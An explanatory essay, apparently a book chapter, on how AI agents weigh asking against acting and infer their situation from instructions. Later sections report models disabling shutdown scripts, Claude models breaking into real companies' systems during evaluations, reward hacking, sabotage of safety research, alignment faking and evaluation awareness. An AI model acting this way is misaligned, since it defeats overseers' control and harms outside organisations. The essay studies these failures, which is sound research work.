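Suppose asking a question causes the user 5 units of trouble, and the agent has a 30% chance of making a mistake if it deletes the files without asking. If deletion is permanent, a mistake might cause 100 units of trouble. Going ahead would then cause 0.3 × 100 = 30 units on average, so the agent should ask. If the server keeps deleted files for a month, a mistake might cause only 10 units. The average falls to 3, so the agent should go ahead. With these numbers, the agent needs to be 95% sure before a permanent deletion but only 50% sure before one that the user can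 undo.

Current agents don't seem to weigh the stakes this way. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 families of server-administration tasks based on real incidents. They varied how clearly an instruction stated the intent, how clearly it identified the target, and how much damage the action could do. They tested five set-ups of widely used coding agents, and cues about possible damage had only a weak effect on what the agents did.

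### What the rule needs

The rule works only if *p* is reliable. If the agent is 96% sure but right only 70% of the time, it calculates an expected loss of 4 and deletes the files, although the true expected loss is 30. Part of the problem is that "how sure are you?" is ambiguous. An agent can be certain that a delete command will run correctly and still have little idea whether the user wants the files deleted. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes prompts that make a model report its confidence in the action separately from its uncertainty about the request.

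The rule also assumes that the answer settles the matter. If the user replies "the old ones, obviously", the agent has lost 5 by asking and learned nothing. An answer that raises its confidence from 70% to 90% cuts the expected loss from 30 to 10, so the question is worth 20. An answer that raises it only to 74% is worth 4, less than the 5 lost by asking. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) define the value of a question as the result the agent can expect if it hears the answer and then does its best, minus the result it can expect if it does its best now. They add that a question with little value of its own may still be worth asking if it leads to a better one.

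If the user hasn't decided between A and B, asking her may also lead her to decide, which further clues can't do.

Finally, asking requires someone to be there to answer. If the user has gone home and the disk will be full by midnight, the loss from waiting for her might be 50 instead of 5. Under the rule, the system should then delete, even though the expected loss from deleting is 30. This poor result comes from treating asking and acting on the favoured reading as the only choices.

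### Looking before asking

The agent can often find the answer itself. Suppose that checking the server's settings takes 1 unit of effort, asking takes 5, and checking has a 60% chance of settling what "old" means. If the agent checks first and asks only when that fails, the effort is 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 units on average, compared with 5 for asking immediately. In general, an agent that would otherwise ask should check first whenever checking takes less effort than asking, multiplied by the chance that checking makes the question unnecessary.

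*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of check into an agent. Whenever the agent proposes an action that would change something, such as placing an order, a second model pauses the action. This model searches the earlier results for relevant facts and looks up missing ones with read-only commands. It then approves the action or sends it back with the conflicting evidence. In one example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but her shopping cart already contains three other things. Without the check, the agent orders the whole cart, whereas with it, the agent sees the extra items and orders only what is on the list.

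The researchers also examined 30 failed runs in each of two test environments, all by GPT-5-mini without the check. In AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps, the agent had never obtained the information it needed in 11 runs, and had obtained it but overlooked it in 10. In ALFWorld, the simulated house, it had never obtained the information in 8 runs and had obtained but overlooked it in 20, so looking things up would not have fixed most of those failures.

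On AppWorld's harder tasks, ACCORD raised the share that GPT-5-mini completed from 42.0% to 62.6%, and the share that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed from 73.4% to 84.2%. Instructions alone produced much of this gain. When Jiang and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to explore first and to inspect contents instead of guessing, without adding the second model, it completed 60.4%. The second model mattered more on the easier tasks, where the instructions raised GPT-5-mini's share from 63.7% to 72.0% and the full system raised it to 78.0%.

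When the model criticised its own proposed actions, its success on the harder tasks fell slightly, to 40.1%. The researchers often saw it reject actions because of false, unchecked assumptions about the environment.

Checking takes extra computation, and it works only if the environment contains the answer. A company policy that daily logs must be kept for 90 days would make B very unlikely. But if everything on the server fits A and B equally well, more searching only delays asking.

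### Assuming, and doing the safe part first

An agent can also choose a reading, tell the user which one it chose, and carry on. A mistake then does less harm because the user can correct it sooner. DWIM's TRUSTING mode did something similar by printing a message about each correction it made. But the message only helps if the user reads it while the mistake can still be corrected, so it can't help after a permanent deletion.

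In the log example, the agent has a better option. Both readings involve deleting the archived logs, so it can delete those, leave the daily files alone and tell the user what it did. That finishes the job if she meant A. If she meant B, she has to send another message, which is about as much trouble as answering a question. The agent thinks B is 70% likely, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, compared with 5 for asking first and 30 for acting on B. The agent should therefore act on the reading it considers *less* likely. The simple rule misses this option because it only compares asking with acting on the more likely reading.

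When the readings have no safe part in common, the agent may be able to start with a step it can reverse. It could move the doubtful files to a holding folder for a week, which would reduce the harm from a mistake from 100 to perhaps 10. But moving files within the same disk frees no space, which may have been the only reason for the request.

Stopping makes sense when the agent is unsure, the action is permanent and nobody can answer. But stopping can also do harm. Suppose a full disk would crash a service overnight, and deleting on a guess carries an expected loss of 30. The agent should still wait if the crash would cause a loss of 20, but waiting is worse if the loss would be 50.

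All of this requires the agent to notice that it is making an assumption. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes ProvenanceGuard, a program designed to catch the assumptions that an agent misses. It intercepts each proposed tool call and tries to trace it to evidence in the user's request, the tools' documentation or the results so far. It checks whether the tool suits the task, whether each value the agent filled in has a source, and whether the context supports only one reading of the request. If a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and the agent proposes to send him $30, the tool is wrong. If the user asks it to "handle" some payment requests and it starts paying them, the tool may be suitable, but nothing in the context shows that "handle" meant "pay". The program can then block the call and have the agent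 ask the user.

Compared with a language model that simply judged whether each action was acceptable, ProvenanceGuard cut the error rate on runs with a misaligned action from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another, averaged over 11 underlying models. On the second benchmark, it also interrupted fewer of the runs that completed their task, 13.0% rather than 31.2%.

Requiring a single supported reading is stricter than the ask-or-act rule. It makes sense before a payment, but an agent that applied it to the name of a temporary file would ask about a choice that hardly matters. Evidence tracing is more widely useful because an agent that finds an unsupported value can then consider how serious a mistake would be.

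### Systems that learn when to ask

A model may have trouble noticing what a task description lacks while it is working on the task. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent edit the code while another watched for missing information. They tested the pair on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software problems that Vijayvargiya and colleagues also used. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.40% of the problems, compared with 61.20% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

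A blog post about the paper, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), gives more results. Claude solved 54.80% of the problems when it couldn't ask questions and 70.40% when it had the full descriptions, so the pair closed nearly the whole gap. The pair asked about 68.8% of the problems. It solved 76.92% of the rest, and an agent that couldn't ask solved 77.56%, so not asking seems to have made almost no difference on those problems. If those two figures cover the same problems, success on the problems the pair did ask about rose from roughly 44% to 66%.

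*CONTRA* (2026) reports that the pair's approach often misses necessary questions. It proposes generating many candidate questions, then discarding those that are redundant or irrelevant. With a limit of five questions, its method balanced catching necessary questions and avoiding needless ones better than the earlier methods did, with each of four underlying models. The comparison comes from the paper that proposes the competing method, and it used a different benchmark.

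Neither approach directly measures the value of a question. A run that succeeds after a question might have succeeded without it. During training, *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stops at a point in a task and completes it several times from there, with the same hidden user goal. In some runs, the agent first receives the answer to a particular question, such as the travel dates. In the others, it carries on as it normally would, which can include asking its own questions. The difference between the average scores is the value of that question to that agent.

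A small predictor learns to estimate this value from the conversation, and the finished agent asks only when the estimate is above zero. The predictor has to keep learning alongside the agent, because the agent gains more from a question as it gets better at using answers and less as it gets better at working without them. When the researchers stopped updating the predictor early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

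The value of a question is different from the amount of information in its answer. Suppose an agent must choose for a user between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when she has to arrive could decide the choice, but asking which airline she prefers couldn't change it, even though the answer would reveal something about her. Or suppose an agent has to guess a coin toss and can ask about either the coin or the roll of a thousand-sided die. The roll carries about ten times as much information, but an agent that knew it would still guess the coin correctly only half the time.

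The distinction also matters in training. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward questions for reducing uncertainty about the user's goal. But when Huang, Zhang and colleagues used information to choose which questions their agent practised asking, it solved 23.3% of a set of airline customer-service tasks, compared with 35.0% when they used predicted value and 26.7% when they used neither. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

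CLEAT, built on the small open model Qwen3-4B, had the best average score in all ten test settings. On IN3, a set of vague and complete instructions, it asked questions on 85.6% of the vague ones. Across both kinds, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time, compared with 77.47% for the best alternative. Its questions recovered about 68% of the missing details, weighted by importance, so it was better at recognising that something was missing than at getting all the missing details.

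One alternative was close to the rule at the start of this section. The model estimated its own chance of success with and without asking a question, and asked when the difference was large enough. This method made the right decision on 71.91% of the IN3 instructions. This suggests that a small model's own estimates are a weak basis for the rule, although CLEAT's training also improved how the agent worked, which accounts for some of the gap between the two methods.

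All the users in these tests were simulated, and asking a question carried no penalty unless the benchmark imposed one or limited the number of turns. The results are therefore better evidence of how much questions help than of how much they burden users.

### How training discourages questions

Edwards and Schuster write that current agents are largely optimised to work autonomously. Ordinary training could have this effect. Developers often show a rater two replies to the same request and train the model towards the one the rater prefers. Suppose one reply to "delete the old logs" is a command that deletes the archive, and the other asks which logs the user means. A rater who takes "the old logs" to mean the archive sees that only the command finishes the job, so she picks it without having to consider users who meant other logs.

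Many benchmarks have the same bias against asking questions. If a test supplies a complete problem and grades only the final code, a question can't raise the score and may waste a turn. A developer who selects models on such tests learns little about how the models work with people. In SWE-INTERACT, a benchmark from Scale Labs, a simulated user starts with a vague request and reveals the requirements gradually. The best models solve about 50% of the tasks when they get all the requirements in one turn, but only 25% in conversation. The conversational versions also include revisions and new constraints, so failing to ask probably explains only part of the drop.

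Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy, in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2025), is to score a reply by what happens later in the conversation. As M R and colleagues describe it, the researchers take an ambiguous request and simulate several users, each with a different interpretation. The model proposes clarifying questions, and each simulated user answers according to her own interpretation. The researchers then check how well the model recovers what each user meant from her answer, and train it to prefer the questions that lead to the best results.

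In the logs example, half the simulated users want only the archive deleted and half want everything before today deleted. If the model asks "Only the archive, or everything before today?", it can make the right deletion for all of them. If it asks "Which server?", every user gives the same answer, so the model still has to guess and is right for half. A command that deletes the archive without asking would also be right for half. A rater who sees only the first reply may prefer the command, but the first question scores higher when the next turn is included.

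M R and colleagues extended the idea to conversations with several questions. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant, built on Qwen3-8B, then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

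With one question per hidden detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant couldn't ask anything, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. When it could decide how many questions to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered between 7 and 13 points less on average.

Training a model to ask questions doesn't have to weaken its other skills. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) describes a fine-tuned coding model that asked questions in about 64% of its responses to problems that needed clarification. Its rate of good questions was about 52%, more than double that of the models it was compared with, and it remained competitive at writing code.

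### The cost of too many questions

Rewarding questions can create the opposite problem, in which the system asks too many and the user has to answer them all. In the experiment with paired coding agents, Kimi K2.6 solved exactly as many problems as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but asked far more questions. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* reports that Kimi asked questions on 87% of the problems, with an average of 8.71 each time, while Claude averaged 3.06. Over all the problems, that is an average of about 7.6 questions for Kimi and 2.1 for Claude. With a penalty of 5 per question, the average penalty per problem is 38 for Kimi and about 11 for Claude. Kimi's user would have good reason to complain, though this doesn't prove that the extra questions were useless, because the two models differ in other ways.

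Some questions are badly chosen. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) describes a request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting it and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and how to handle their ID, and took three turns to get to the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and sorted the list in ascending order.

Real people run out of patience with questions quickly. M R and colleagues had 76 participants describe a photograph so that an assistant could recreate it. Participants could answer up to 15 questions per image and earn a bonus for good results, but they typically answered three. They answered an average of 2.81 questions with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one. With the trained assistant, they also finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534, and the final images moved closer to the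 originals.

However, the trained assistant asked longer questions and people gave longer answers, and the average conversation grew from about 195 words to 267. The researchers caution that none of this measures mental effort. The participants also had the right answer in front of them throughout, while a user who is asked which logs she needs may have to find out.

Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. A user who has approved nine harmless requests may approve the tenth without reading it. The agent would then treat the matter as settled, even though her reply is almost no evidence of what she wants.

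Needless questions cause much more delay when an agent works unattended. Suppose it has ten tasks to do overnight, and any question stops it until morning. If it needlessly interrupts 13.0% of tasks, the rate at which ProvenanceGuard interrupted successful runs, it has about a 25% chance of finishing all ten without stopping, assuming the interruptions are independent. At the simpler judge's rate of 31.2%, the chance is about 2%.

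Many gaps appear only after work begins, so a system can't ask every question before the user leaves, though doing so would help. With Claude, the more successful pair of coding agents asked 41.8% of its questions early in the work and 43.4% in the middle, according to the blog post. The single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late, when it may already have committed to an approach.

Before the user goes home, an agent assigned to clean up a server overnight should ask about anything that could cause a permanent loss. If a new doubt comes up at 2 a.m., the agent can keep working. It can check the company's policies, delete the files that every plausible reading of its instructions covers, move on to tasks that don't depend on the answer, and leave the doubtful files in place with one clear question for the morning.

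## What an instruction tells a model about its circumstances

When an agent is unsure whether to delete some files and leaves a question for someone to answer in the morning, it assumes that the files matter and that somebody will read the question. It may have little besides the wording of its instructions to tell it whether these assumptions are true. "pls delete the old logs, disk nearly full" sounds like a colleague with a working server. "You are an autonomous agent. Your objective is to delete the old logs" sounds more like a researcher running an experiment. If the message also offers points for each file removed, it sounds like a game, and people try things in games that they would never try at work.

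An instruction is therefore evidence about the world as well as about what somebody wants, and the agent has to infer both together, as it did with the user's meaning and her way of speaking. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the instruction is "remove every log you can reach". On a working server, 20% of the people who type this mean it literally, and the rest expect the agent to spare things like audit records. In an exercise, 90% mean it literally. If the agent is 90% sure it is on a working server, the probability that the instruction is meant literally is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 27%. If it is 90% sure it is in an exercise, the probability is 83%, so a mistake about the setting can reverse which reading it finds more likely.

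### Shutdown as part of the puzzle

A dispute about shutdown shows how hard it can be to tell this kind of misreading from a bad motive. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gave language models easy arithmetic problems on a computer. The model fetched each problem with a command and had to submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, it saw a notice that its next request for a problem would shut the machine down. The model could make the request anyway and fail to finish, or disable the shutdown script and carry on. In Palisade's first experiments, in 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs.

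*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) presents the full study, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all subverted the shutdown at least sometimes. Some models did so in up to 97% of trials even though their instructions explicitly forbade it. In the first experiments, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 never resisted, whether or not Palisade told them to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's codex-mini resisted in 47% of runs after Palisade told it to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task".

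Palisade tried several wordings of the shutdown instruction, including one to finish the task unless a shutdown notice appeared, one with "YOU MUST" in capitals, and one that ranked the shutdown instruction above every other. Clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the shutdown script. Adding that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, increased resistance in every model that Palisade tried it on. That looks like a wish to survive, but Palisade acknowledged that such a dramatic line also makes the situation harder to believe.

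Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment in 2025 and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted. They used a stricter measure, counting the model as complying only if it responded to the notice by immediately requesting the next problem. With no earlier mention of a shutdown, it complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. The other 93% included runs in which it tried to submit its answers early, so not all of them were sabotage. When the user's message said that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it, compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining runs, the model wrote that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress.

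In 33% of the non-compliant runs without the advance warning and 89% of those with it, Gemini's reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown was itself the puzzle to solve. (A second copy of Gemini classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample.) These shares work out to about 307 of 1,000 runs without the warning and 142 with it. Failures without this suspicion fell much further, from about 623 to 18, so the warning removed nearly all the failures in which the model was just trying to finish its work.

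The researchers then told the model to put allowing the shutdown before everything else and to keep requesting problems. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and it still did when they added that a newer model would replace it and that its own copy would be wiped. With the same two wordings, o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time the order to shut down came after the task was finished. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. They compared the model to a player in an escape room who finds the key, hears a voice announce that taking it will end the game, and probably assumes that the voice is part of the game.

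A critic objected that this explanation missed what was worrying about the result. Shutdown gets in the way of almost any task, so an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid it. AI researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* when very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. An explicit order can outweigh the reason to avoid shutdown, as it did here, but that doesn't show the reason was absent. Developers also can't list every unwanted step in a prompt, and an agent that has learned to accept shutdown might still do something else that nobody thought to forbid.

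One of the researchers replied that there are two kinds of shutdown avoidance. An agent may avoid shutdown because it would fail its current task if it were shut down, or because training has made it want to keep running whatever the task. He thought the first kind explained all the results, and that the experiment therefore provided no evidence of the second, though it couldn't rule it out. This did little to reassure the critic, who thought an agent that concludes in every session that shutdown would get in its way is about as dangerous as one that always wants to survive. The researcher considered the difference central, because if the goal comes from the instructions, people can use the same instructions to set a limit that takes priority over it.

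The critic doubted that a general line such as "your real goal is to follow the user's intent" would have stopped the resistance. The researcher agreed, because the model didn't know what the user's intent was. In some runs, it had concluded that the real test was whether it could find the shutdown script and disable it. A model that believes this can try to do what the user wants and still sabotage the shutdown, so an instruction to follow the user's intent can't correct its mistake about the situation.

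Later small-scale replications support the DeepMind result. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project sprint organised by BlueDot repeated Palisade's experiment with o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. When the participant adapted DeepMind's wording, the model resisted in none of 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Another experimenter rewrote the task as a scoring scheme in which the model earned points for allowing the shutdown once the notice had appeared. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never resisted and codex-mini resisted once. The experimenter suspected that these models behave as if an automatic grader were about to score them, as one did throughout much of their training.

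It is still unclear why DeepMind's wording worked. Palisade's own clarified prompts worked less well, even in DeepMind's version of the experiment. DeepMind's wording ranked the two instructions, but it also explained what complying involved, because the model had sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether, believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. The success could mean that the model now understood its situation, or only that one instruction now outweighed the other. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by changing only the setting, for example by explaining that an administrator needs the machine back, without mentioning priority.

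The position of an instruction may also affect how a model interprets it. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to allow shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising, because OpenAI trains its models to rank developers' instructions above users'. Perhaps models treat the system prompt as background and the user's message as the task. The models' own explanations don't account for the result. When the instruction was in the user's message, they often cited the developer's higher authority as their reason for ignoring it, yet they resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt and so had that authority.

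### When the description is false

Gemini correctly judged that it was in a test but misunderstood what the test required. Mistaking a real situation for a test can do far more damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the six runs by searching 141,006 evaluation runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and reached Hugging Face.

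The Claude models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they had to break into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic had told them in the prompt that the environment was a simulation and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the exercises. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

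In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It eventually wrote in all four runs that the company's systems were real, but it didn't stop in any of them. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 came close to the right answer when it wrote early on that, if this was the real internet, its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the genuine authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged them. (A model's training data ends some time before people use the model, so the present can look invented.) It never reconsidered, and when automated systems elsewhere reacted to what it had done, it took them for scripted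 characters.

An internal research model also treated real machines as part of the exercise for most of its run. It then noticed that a machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the challenge, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

One false sentence in a prompt can continue to mislead a model despite a good deal of contrary evidence. To use made-up numbers, suppose that after reading that it has no internet access, a model thinks there is a 1% chance that its targets are real. It then sees three independent signs that they are. If each sign is 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds rise from 1:99 to 8,000:99, and the model should be almost 99% sure that the targets are real. But designers of these exercises often include realistic details, as Anthropic points out. If each sign is only twice as likely on the real internet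 as in a simulation, the probability rises to only 7%.

Even a 7% chance that the target is a real company should be enough for a model to stop an attack. If breaking into a real company causes 1,000 units of harm and abandoning an exercise causes 5, going ahead causes about 70 units of harm on average, while stopping causes at most 5. The model should therefore stop without first settling whether the company is real.

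Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says the models arguably had good reason to think they were in a simulation. That explanation is fair for the first contact with a realistic target but less convincing for what followed. The company writes that models which recognised a real system and kept going did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its detailed account gives that reasoning for only two of Opus 4.7's four runs. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed. Only the newest of the three models stopped, which Anthropic finds encouraging, though it warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

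Anthropic thinks that Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. The models relied on a description, "You have no internet access", to decide what the machines in front of them were. They could have obeyed a limit, such as "Attack only these two machines", whether or not that description was true. A company decides what its agent may do, but its description of the agent's surroundings can still be wrong. An agent therefore has good reason to treat the factual parts of its instructions as testimony, which is usually reliable but sometimes mistaken.

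### Permission during training

A description of the setting can have a longer-lasting effect if it is part of the model's training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on recorded sessions in which an assistant deletes logs without asking. If the prompts don't mention this behavior, the model may learn that assistants like itself delete things without asking. It may be less likely to change how it behaves elsewhere if every prompt says "delete without asking", because the instruction explains the deletions.

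*Inoculation prompting* uses this effect deliberately. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits an unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model picked up both habits. When the training prompts began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. In another experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the researchers added the line only to the Spanish half. The trained model then reliably answered in French.

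The same group used the method against *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. A model trained to write insecure code may, for instance, start expressing hostility to people. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this wider effect in three settings, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A line describing subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded line that omitted the errors did not.

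Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising to the model, so that training changes its general behaviour less. In an experiment that supports this, they taught a small model to link invented names with habits such as answering in Spanish. A training instruction that used one of these names worked only after the model had learned what the name implied.

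In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to *reward hacking*, getting a high score from a grader without doing the task the grader was meant to measure. They trained Qwen-2-7B on coding solutions that passed the visible test by returning a fixed value. When the training instruction was to write code that worked only on the visible test, the model later hacked less and solved more problems properly. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than it had before any training, even though every training example was a hack. Unrelated instructions worked much less well.

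One proposed method is to test instructions before training and choose the one that best brings out the unwanted behaviour. In four cases, the correlation between how well an instruction did this and how well it later protected the model was between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth case, the Qwen model, the method failed because none of the instructions produced any hacking before training, although some of them later protected the model well. Small changes of wording could also matter a lot. In a test where models learned to agree with users' mistaken sums, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked and "Respond as if the above solution is correct" largely didn't. In its summary of this research, Anthropic calls the correlation noisy and adds that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

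These experiments trained models on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so permission to cheat could also make it cheat more during training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models exploited a loophole at rates near 100% while the training prompt contained such a line, and almost never after it was removed.

Anthropic tried the method on a larger scale in November 2025. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and also began to reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it tried to sabotage the work. Further training on human feedback made it behave well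 in conversation but not in programming tasks. A training prompt that allowed reward hacking greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while a prompt that strictly forbade hacking led to the most misbehaviour. Anthropic says it already uses the method in training Claude.

A ban on cheating can make things worse, odd as that seems, because a model that cheats despite the ban and is rewarded for it has practised ignoring people's wishes. If the model had permission to cheat, the same code would be rewarded, but writing it would not suggest that the model ignores what people want.

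Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the benefit of giving a model permission to cheat, using the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. Models trained without permission became more misaligned as they learned to cheat. Models trained with permission also cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. Golechha and colleagues, however, found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

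Jose and Stastny then tried to supply the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view in debates. But after it learned to cheat without a permitting prompt, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. The model could state the rule that made its cheating acceptable, but it learned from the cheating as if the rule didn't exist. This is a reason not to rely only on a model's own answers when testing how it understands its setting.

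Inoculation can also leave a model oddly sensitive to wording. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked a question in the same unusual format, models trained without that instruction gave Hitler's name as their own in 31% of replies, while most of the inoculated models did so in at most 1%. When the researchers put the instruction back, the figure was close to 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the name back in a substantial share of replies, although it means the opposite.

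A competent reader would take the second sentence as a reason *not* to play a character, but these models apparently treated it as a sign that they were back in the setting where they had learned to play one. The effect varied greatly from one training run to the next, and a different training instruction mostly avoided it. Training closer to Anthropic's, in which the model learned from its own answers, also reduced it. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, Dubiński and colleagues found no misalignment under harmless or opposite instructions after such training. The exact training instruction still produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

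### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Most of the evidence about how models read instructions comes from tests, and a model may infer from the instruction that it is in one. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's belief, stated or not, that somebody is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

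| Developer | Scores, from oldest to newest model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

The newest model from each of the three companies did best, and those companies have released stronger models since. Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because a model that can recognize a test when asked may never consider the possibility otherwise. They also assume, without testing this, that the models answer honestly.

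The measurement is also sensitive to how it is done. When the researchers had six models judge one another's real interactions, 11.25% of the variation in the ratings came from which model had written the transcript, and a fixed set of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. The wording of a question matters too. GPT-5.4 usually said that one set of coding tasks came from a test when asked about their origin, but almost always said that somebody wanted practical work done when asked about the motive behind them. Both answers make sense, since test designers often copy real work, but it is hard to tell from them whether the model had identified the tasks as a test.

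Models' written reasoning gives a lower limit on how often they believe they are being evaluated. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being in an evaluation in up to a third of certain test runs, according to Li and colleagues, and Anthropic saw the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rise from 20% to 80% over its training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention it less than 1% of the time, but this doesn't show that they are unaware. Several groups have found that altering the internal signals that accompany this belief changes how models behave on safety tests, so the belief can affect what a model does.

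When a model recognises a test of how well it reads instructions, the result can be distorted in either direction. Suppose a researcher types "delete the old logs" on a mock server to see whether an agent asks what she means. An agent that recognises the test may guess that she wants caution, and ask a question it would have skipped on a real server. Or it may reason that nobody will miss the files, and delete them more freely. A low rate of asking would then partly reflect a correct judgement that the server isn't real. The same doubt applies to the tests in which agents in simulated shops and houses bought curtains and opened safes without a usable task.

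A good reader of instructions has to work out what setting they belong to, so researchers can't treat a model's suspicion that it is being tested as mere interference. But a habit of suspecting tests works badly where tests are rare. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real interactions for tests, and that 1% of everything it sees is a test. Out of 10,000 interactions, it would flag 80 tests and wrongly flag 1,980 real requests. About 96% of its suspicions would be false, and in each of those cases it might treat a real person's files as fake.

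Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish test results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. An experimenter can also keep the instruction the same and vary the signs of a test around it, to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. If testers often tell models that mock servers are real, models will learn that the statement is weak evidence, and will have less reason to believe it from a user whose server is real.

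## Rules that tell a system how to read instructions

A user's order to stop works only if the agent already tends to take "stop" as she means it, and developers have to train it to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic both start by describing in ordinary language how they want a model to interpret instructions. A developer can then generate thousands of requests, have a second model grade each reply against the written guidance, and reinforce the replies that score well. After enough training, the model no longer needs to look up the guidance.

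Vague guidance can teach a model a habit that nobody chose, because much depends on how the grader reads it. Suppose the guidance is to be careful with deletions, and the grader takes "careful" to mean asking first. The model will learn to ask about "delete the old logs" every time, even on a server where deleting only the archived logs and deleting everything except today's file would remove the same files.

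### OpenAI's order of authority

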